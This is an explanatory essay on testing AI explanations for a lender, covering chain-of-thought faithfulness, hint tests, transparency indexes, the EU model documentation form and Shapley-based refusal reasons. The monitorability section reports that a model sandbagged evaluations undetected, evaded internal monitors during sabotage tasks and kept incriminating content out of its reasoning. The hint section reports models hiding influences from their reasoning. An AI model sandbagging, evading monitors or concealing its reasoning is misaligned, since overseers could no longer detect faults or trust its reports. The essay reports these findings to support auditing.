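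Task-level evaluation doesn't require the weights, but it is harder to design than for the credit model because officers might ask for different things, such as a summary of a 60-page file or a letter to an applicant. An explanation that helps with one task may be useless for the other. The lender should test a sample of the tasks its staff do and report the results for each type.

It also needs a more detailed score than right or wrong. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the answer is free of errors only about 82% of the time. The lender could measure how many false claims officers catch with and without highlighted sources, how many true claims they wrongly reject, and how long they take. The earlier experiment in which GPT-5.1 gave advice about used cars tested a single short decision per car, so it doesn't show whether explanations help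 people check a long summary.

### Written reasoning as a fifth kind of evidence

Many current models write out steps before they give a final answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A provider may offer it as an explanation. This is appealing because it requires no separate explanation method and a loan officer can read the text without training.

A model's explanation of an answer it has already given is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer than the steps it wrote beforehand. Those steps become part of the model's input, so they can affect the answer. A reply to an officer who later asks "Why did you say that?" comes too late to affect it. Neither text records the calculations inside the network, so the developer has to test whether each is faithful, as with any other explanation.

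One test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after someone reverses a crucial step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it, or paraphrased it. They found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

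### Whether models mention a hint

Other experiments add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they look for a mention of the hint in its reasoning.

Anthropic researchers ran a well-known version in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign of completeness.

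Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models in March 2026, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So an assessor can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful reasoning, or that one provider's result applies to another provider's model.

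People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. They diverged in 92.5% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best rate in Young's test. The second analysis counts every case in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, so it may include mistakes that some models would have made without the hint.

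The percentages also depend on who or what grades the reasoning. Young reports that three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. An assessor should read a sample of the reasoning and not rely only on the reported rate.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Their reasoning was 96% as similar across the two answers as it was when the answer stayed the same. Some similarity is natural because the background facts don't change, but reasoning that fits either answer equally well doesn't explain much about why a model chose one over the other.

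A lender can run a hint test on its own files. It could add "The branch manager hopes we can approve this one" to some test applications, count how often the recommendation changes, and check whether the model's output mentions the manager.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Developers also use written reasoning to monitor models for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. A model can be hard to monitor even if everything it writes is true, because it may leave out the part that would reveal the misbehaviour.

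OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

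These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

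Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

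### Why written reasoning is still useful

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help people find problems. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor only needs text that tends to differ when the model is doing something unsafe, not an exact account of the model's calculations. OpenAI has said that monitoring reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo.

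Suppose an improper influence appears in a model's written reasoning in only 40% of the cases it affects. An assessor who read ten such cases would have a more than 99% chance of seeing it at least once, if the cases were independent (1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994). The reasoning would therefore be quite good for finding a recurring fault. But the influence would be missing from the reasoning in 60% of individual cases, so the reasoning would be a poor basis for telling an applicant why the lender declined them.

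An assessor should therefore follow up a suspicious statement in the reasoning, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong. If the reasoning mentions the branch manager's wishes, the lender can remove the sentence about them from the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their main general-purpose model. The December 2025 edition has 100 yes/no indicators: 34 on how the company built the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the index team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could contest the results.

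The companies' average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Twelve companies published evaluations of their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

The average was 58 in 2024, but growing secrecy does not explain the whole fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and added new ones. According to Wan and colleagues, only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The scores also cover models such as OpenAI's o3 that companies have since replaced.

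The bigger limitation for a checklist on explanations is that none of the 100 indicators covers attributions, neurons, or whether explanations help people. The closest ones are about whether the company releases the weights, describes the architecture in detail, and shows users the intermediate tokens, which include written reasoning. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that the company is open about how it builds and sells its models, but not that anyone can explain a particular answer.

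The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers a way to comply. The code's transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), includes a Model Documentation Form for similar information. According to The Decoder, the form covers architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, so it too describes the model more than its answers.

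According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers should proactively give some entries to companies that build the model into their own systems. The EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the entries marked for them only if the AI Office asks, and its request must state the legal basis and purpose. A lender that builds a loan assistant on a rented model should therefore ask the provider for the entries meant for such companies. A lender whose staff only use a chatbot probably can't demand them. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

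By the 2025 edition, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the full code, and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too recent to have caused the difference.

### What a company that rents a model can answer

A lender that rents a language model can answer more of the checklist than it might expect, because it controls the prompts and documents and knows what its staff do with the answers:

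| Question | What the lender can test itself | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the prompt matter most? | Remove documents singly and in groups, with repeated runs | Output probabilities, which would reduce the number of runs |
| Which passages lay behind this statement? | Remove sentences and check whether the statement still appears | Gradients, for methods such as Integrated Gradients |
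| Which internal parts matter? | Nothing directly | The weights, or tests that the assessor chooses and the provider runs |
| Do explanations help staff? | Compare officers with and without them on real tasks | Notice of any change to the model during the test |
| Is the written reasoning faithful? | Plant hints, if the provider shows the reasoning | The full reasoning instead of a summary, and the provider's own test results |

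For the third question, "we don't know, because the provider doesn't give us access" is an acceptable answer, and much better than pasting in published research about a different model. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk, so banks have to decide for themselves how much of this evidence is enough.

Some questions that aren't about explanations also need an answer from the provider. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests asking which data the provider used for training, how it handles the information users enter, and how it monitors the model after release.

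The lender should record the exact model version with every test result, because a provider can replace the model behind an API without the lender changing anything. In the 2025 index, six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, hadn't disclosed how they number and retire versions. If the provider won't announce changes, the lender can rerun a small fixed set of prompts every week and repeat the full tests if the answers change.

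## Filling in and scoring a checklist

A lender that rents a language model will have to leave some of the checklist unanswered. The lender with the two-neuron credit model can answer more of it because it has full access to the model. The completed checklist below is invented, but its figures come from the earlier calculations.

### A grading scale

Each claim gets one of four grades:

- **0, no evidence:** the developer offers only an assertion, or nothing.
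- **1, method applied:** the developer ran a stated method with stated settings, but the result hasn't passed a test of this claim.
- **2, method tested:** the result passed a test that a wrong explanation could have failed.
- **3, shown to help the intended user:** the claim meets grade 2, and the people it is for did their real task better with the explanation than without it.

Grade 3 includes grade 2 because a false explanation can also raise people's accuracy by persuading them to follow a model that is usually right.

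| | Feature ranking | Input highlighting | Neuron importance | Task-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Debt and missed payments affect decisions; new accounts don't | The most strongly highlighted feature is the main reason for this decline | Decisions depend on h1, not h2 | Explanations help loan officers decide |
| Method and settings | Permutation importance over the eight possible applicants, counting changed decisions | Integrated Gradients on the score, all-zero baseline, 20 steps | Setting each neuron to 0 for all eight applicants | None yet |
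| Result | Debt 25%, missed payments 25%, new accounts 0% | Debt 2, missed payment 2, new account 3 | h1 changes two decisions, h2 none | None |
| Test | Passed: setting debt or missed payments to 0 for everyone changes two decisions; new accounts, none | Failed: without the new account, the lender still declines | Passed: with averages instead of zeros, h1 changes four decisions, h2 none | None |
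| Limits | Treats all eight kinds of applicant as equally common | Explains the score, not the decision | A larger network would need tests on groups of neurons | Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct would take about 56 officers per group |
| Grade | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highlighting did pass two other tests. Its attributions add up to the score of 7, and they change when someone randomises the weights in the last step. The developer could therefore get a 2 for the narrower claim that the new account added the most points compared with an applicant with none of the three features. If an assessor graded Integrated Gradients as a method instead of grading each claim, the lender might be able to use that 2 to justify a misleading refusal notice.

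### Three documents from one record

The developer needs a list of possible faults, each with a way to investigate it:

- A new account adds 3 points but never changes a decision. Before anyone lowers the threshold, rerun all eight cases at the new value.
- A missed payment adds nothing for an applicant without high debt. Ask the credit staff whether they intended this, and check it against repayment records.
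- The highlighting puts the new account first for a decline it didn't cause. Recompute the attributions from the decision, or compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed.
- One simple rule makes the same eight decisions as the network. Find out whether the lender needs the network at all.

The assessor's summary can be much shorter:

> This version of the model declines applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment, and nobody else. The lender should not use the current highlighting to explain declines. The lender has no evidence that explanations improve its officers' decisions.

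The assessor should attach a list of checks to rerun. All eight cases should go through the live system, in case it differs from the copy the developer supplied. The highlighting should be rerun with more steps to check that the total stays at 7. The assessor should also choose some real declined applications at random and trace each yes/no feature back to the original documents, because if a clerical error made a feature wrong, an explanation that faithfully describes how the system used it still gives the applicant a wrong reason.

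The declined applicant gets a refusal notice:

> We declined your application because you have high debt and a missed payment on your record. Our scoring system counts these against an applicant only when both are present. If either had been absent and everything else the same, it would have approved your application. Please tell us if our information about either one is wrong.

A real notice would also need any standard wording the law requires. The lender should write "would have approved" rather than "will approve", because it may change the model before the applicant reapplies.

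The applicant can't undo a genuine missed payment. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes this point about payment history in general, and argues that attributions show why someone looked risky but not which realistic changes would be enough. Under the current model, reducing the debt would be enough for this applicant. The lender could make the notice more useful by adding the level at which it stops counting debt as high.

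### Why the notice leaves out the new account

Shapley values with an all-zero baseline assign 3 points to the new account and 2 to each of the other two features, so a lender that copied the top reason from its software would cite the new account.

The trouble comes from comparing the applicant with the all-zero baseline, which represents the best possible applicant. A refusal notice has to explain why this person didn't pass, and passing takes much less than perfection. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a Wells Fargo proposal for choosing refusal reasons, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe several possible reference applicants. They say lenders commonly use someone with the best or nearly the best value on every feature. Alternatives include a more typical approved applicant, the closest one who would pass, and the closest one who differs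 only in features the refused applicant can change.

The choice matters a lot for the example applicant. Three of the eight possible applicants score 3, just below the threshold of 3.5, and all three have a new account:

| Approved applicant used for comparison | Debt | Missed payment | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features (score 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| New account only (score 3) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
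| New account and high debt (score 3) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New account and missed payment (score 3) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three who score 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The new account can't explain why the lender declined this applicant and approved three others who also had one.

The lender should name debt and the missed payment together because neither adds any points alone. If the notice listed them separately, the applicant might think they had to fix both. Shanklin and colleagues point out that US rules don't require the lender to describe how a factor counted against someone, so the sentence about the combination is optional. It is still worth including because it is short and tells the applicant that fixing either one would be enough.

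Someone could reasonably object to leaving out the new account, because it supplied 3 of the 7 points in the model's scoring and the official interpretation of Regulation B forbids lenders to omit a principal reason. The interpretation also describes two ways of choosing reasons. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing mark, which supports the notice above. The other compares the applicant with all applicants. Shapley values measured from the average of the eight give each feature 1.5 points, so a lender using that comparison would have no basis for leaving out the new account. The narrower comparison seems better because it explains the refusal, but neither the mathematics nor the regulation requires it.

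The order of the two reasons is also debatable. A lender that compared the applicant only with people who differ in features the applicant can change would give debt as the only reason. That is practical advice, but it would give the applicant no reason to check whether the missed payment was recorded in error.

### When the comparison group changes the reason

In the table, the three applicants who narrowly pass count equally. Suppose instead that 80% of such people have a new account and high debt, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The weighted average then gives debt 0.6 points and the missed payment 3.4. The lender's choice of comparison group can change the leading reason even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

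Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how often the leading reason for declining an applicant changes with the comparison group. They trained a model on artificial applicants whose true default risk they knew, repeated the simulation five times, and examined 400 declined applicants each time. They compared each one with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, once choosing the 50 at random and once choosing those whose records the model treated most like the declined applicant's. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants.

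By contrast, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula while keeping the same comparison group changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group mattered much more than errors in the model.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with the random group, who also used 53% on average, overdue payments were by far the largest reason. When the applicant was compared with the similar group, who all had overdue payments but used only 27% of their credit, revolving credit came first. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change between the two explanations was unusually large. Both explanations are accurate, so a lender should fix its comparison group in advance, use the same rule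 for everyone and record that rule.

They also warn against confusing the reason for a refusal with evidence about default. Suppose applicants with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and one applicant's credit-card information raises their estimated risk to 20%. That information helps predict default. But if a file contains two copies of the same overdue-payment indicator, either copy adds nothing once the lender knows the other, even though the model may use both to decline the applicant. A lender therefore can't choose refusal reasons by asking which feature adds the most information about default.

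### Which field to name

Real credit files contain groups of related fields. Utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the credit limit, so changing only the limit would create an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together and giving the group one attribution. But a large attribution for "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the notice should mention high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

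Suppose the example lender counts debt as high when utilisation exceeds 50%, and the applicant owes $8,000 on a limit of $10,000. Either paying the balance down to $5,000 or raising the limit to $16,000 would bring utilisation to 50%. The group's attribution is the same in both cases. To choose a field, the lender has to change the balance or the limit, recalculate utilisation each time, and compare the applicant's values with those of people who passed. The applicant described above owed about twice as much as the similar group, with a similar limit, which suggests describing the problem as utilisation. "High utilisation" is accurate, but "your balance is high compared with your credit limit" would be clearer to most people.

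The sum of separate fields' attributions may not equal their attribution as a group. If three fields add 6 points only when all three are present, Shapley values give each field 2 points. If the developer treats two of those fields as one group, the group gets 3 points, not 4. The record should list the groups, and the lender should define them before computing any reasons.

### When a language model writes the notice

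Some lenders may use a language model to turn attributions into readable prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this with five language models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, including one on German loans. Each model received the applicant's details and the top three SHAP features.

The models generated some plausible but false statements. Particular feature values triggered these statements and were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less accurate explanations. When the prompt disclosed protected attributes, such as sex or age, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the protected attributes removed most of the other differences, but neither measure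 was enough alone.

Even accurate reasons can come with bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested language models on 210 refusals that each had several reasons. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, scored 0.88 for disclosing a true reason but only 0.23 for valid advice about what to change. With a prompt labelled "list-all", its advice score rose to 0.84. This would make sense if each reason alone was enough for a refusal, because fixing only one would not reverse the decision. For the example applicant, by contrast, fixing either problem is enough, and a language model could easily get this wrong too.

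The lender should therefore give the written notice its own entry in the checklist. An assessor can check each sentence in the notice by making the change it describes to the model's input and seeing whether the decision reverses.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A lender may also want a single number to compare explanation methods. Sovrano and colleagues calculate one for each of the AI Act's main explanation duties. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then count only the properties they think a duty requires. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, these fall into three categories:

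- Faithfulness: the explanation includes only features that influenced the output, and leaves out none that did.
- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate them. The resistance to manipulation counts half, because they consider it only partly required.
- Complexity: the explanation is short.

Each rating is divided by 5, and the result for a method is:

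category score = Σ (weight × rating/5) / Σ weights

compliance score = average of the category scores

SHAP's ratings average (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.80, and LIME's average (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.40. Methods whose scope or timing doesn't suit the duty are excluded before scoring. For example, partial-dependence curves get no score for Article 86 because they describe average behaviour.

The decimals make these scores look more objective than they are. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT to estimate the ratings, then checked the literature and revised every one. They say the scores don't prove legal compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't affect the rankings, but they didn't vary their own ratings, which are probably less certain than the weights.

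Published criticism casts doubt on some of those ratings. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, but Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, cites work by Slack and colleagues in which models built to deceive made biased predictions while their SHAP explanations looked harmless. SHAP also gets 5 for including only relevant features, although Huang and Marques-Silva give counterexamples. Lowering the first rating to 1 reduces SHAP's score to 0.73. Lowering the second to 2 as well reduces it to 0.63, which would drop SHAP from first place to fifth. LIME's rating of 1 for stability is better supported, since several researchers have found that its explanations change between runs.

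The score rates a method, not how a lender uses it. SHAP gets 0.80 whether the lender uses the all-zero baseline and wrongly blames the new account for a rejection, or compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed and gives the real reasons.

### How an average hides a failure

Anchors, a method that looks for short if-then rules, comes second for Article 86 although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the scheme treats as mandatory:

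| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Compliance score | Lowest required rating | Passes a minimum of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3 | Yes |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 | No |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3 | Yes |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | No |

Anchors' very short explanations make up for its instability in the scoring, but brevity doesn't help an applicant who gets a different reason each time they ask. Anchors also leads RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build rules, by so little that raising any one of RuleSHAP's five relevant ratings by a single point would put RuleSHAP ahead.

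Dividing by 5 adds to the problem, because a method still gets 0.2 for a property it completely lacks. The lowest possible score for a fully rated method is therefore 0.20, not 0, so LIME's 0.40 is only 0.20 above the minimum.

Setting a minimum score for each required property prevents a high score on one property from making up for a low score on another. With a minimum of 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP pass out of the ten methods. Choosing the minimum takes judgement, since none would pass at 4. If an assessor accepted the criticism of SHAP's resistance to manipulation, only RuleSHAP would pass at 3, although it is built on SHAP and may have the same weakness. A sensible compromise is to use the minimum to reject methods and the average only to compare the rest.

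The lender's own grades of 2, 1, 2 and 0 average 1.25, which is just as uninformative, because the lender could raise the average with more evidence about neurons and still send applicants wrong reasons. The lender should instead set a minimum grade for each use. The stated reasons should have at least grade 2 before the lender sends a refusal notice. The claim that explanations will improve officers' decisions should have grade 3 before the lender makes it to them.

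### When to reopen the record

Every entry should give the model version, the threshold, the comparison group and the date. If any of the first three changes, the lender has to recheck the affected entries.

Retraining is the clearest case. If high debt and missed payments always occur together, retraining could replace the network with the formula 4M + 3N without changing any applicant's score. The new formula would omit debt, so the refusal notice citing debt would be false, and checking only accuracy would not reveal the error.

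A new threshold can make the notice wrong even if the model stays the same. If the lender starts declining everyone who scores 3 or more, the example applicant would still be declined without the missed payment, because their score would only fall to 3. Approval would also require removing the new account, so that account is now one of the reasons for the decline. Using the score for a new purpose can also make the notice wrong. If the lender starts using it to set interest rates, the new account affects the rate even for applicants the lender approves.

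Changes in the applicants can also make old evidence unreliable. Pathak describes a fraud-detection system that stayed 98.46% accurate over a year while its explanations got worse as the data shifted. By the time of an audit, 23% of decisions lacked an adequate explanation. As with the compliance scores, the average hid a worse result in the riskiest category, transactions above $10,000, where the figure was 62%.

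This is weak evidence, because it comes from one independent researcher's account of a single system. The figures are also inconsistent, since the reported rise of 0.8 percentage points a week would add about 42 points over a year, more than the final level of 23%. The measure of quality also falls when SHAP and LIME disagree, which they can do even when both are working correctly. Still, guarding against the problem takes little work. Each month, the lender could regenerate the reasons for a fixed set of old cases and a random sample of recent declines, and report the results separately for each type of loan. It could then reopen the record if the reasons for the old cases change or the recent ones fail the counterfactual check.
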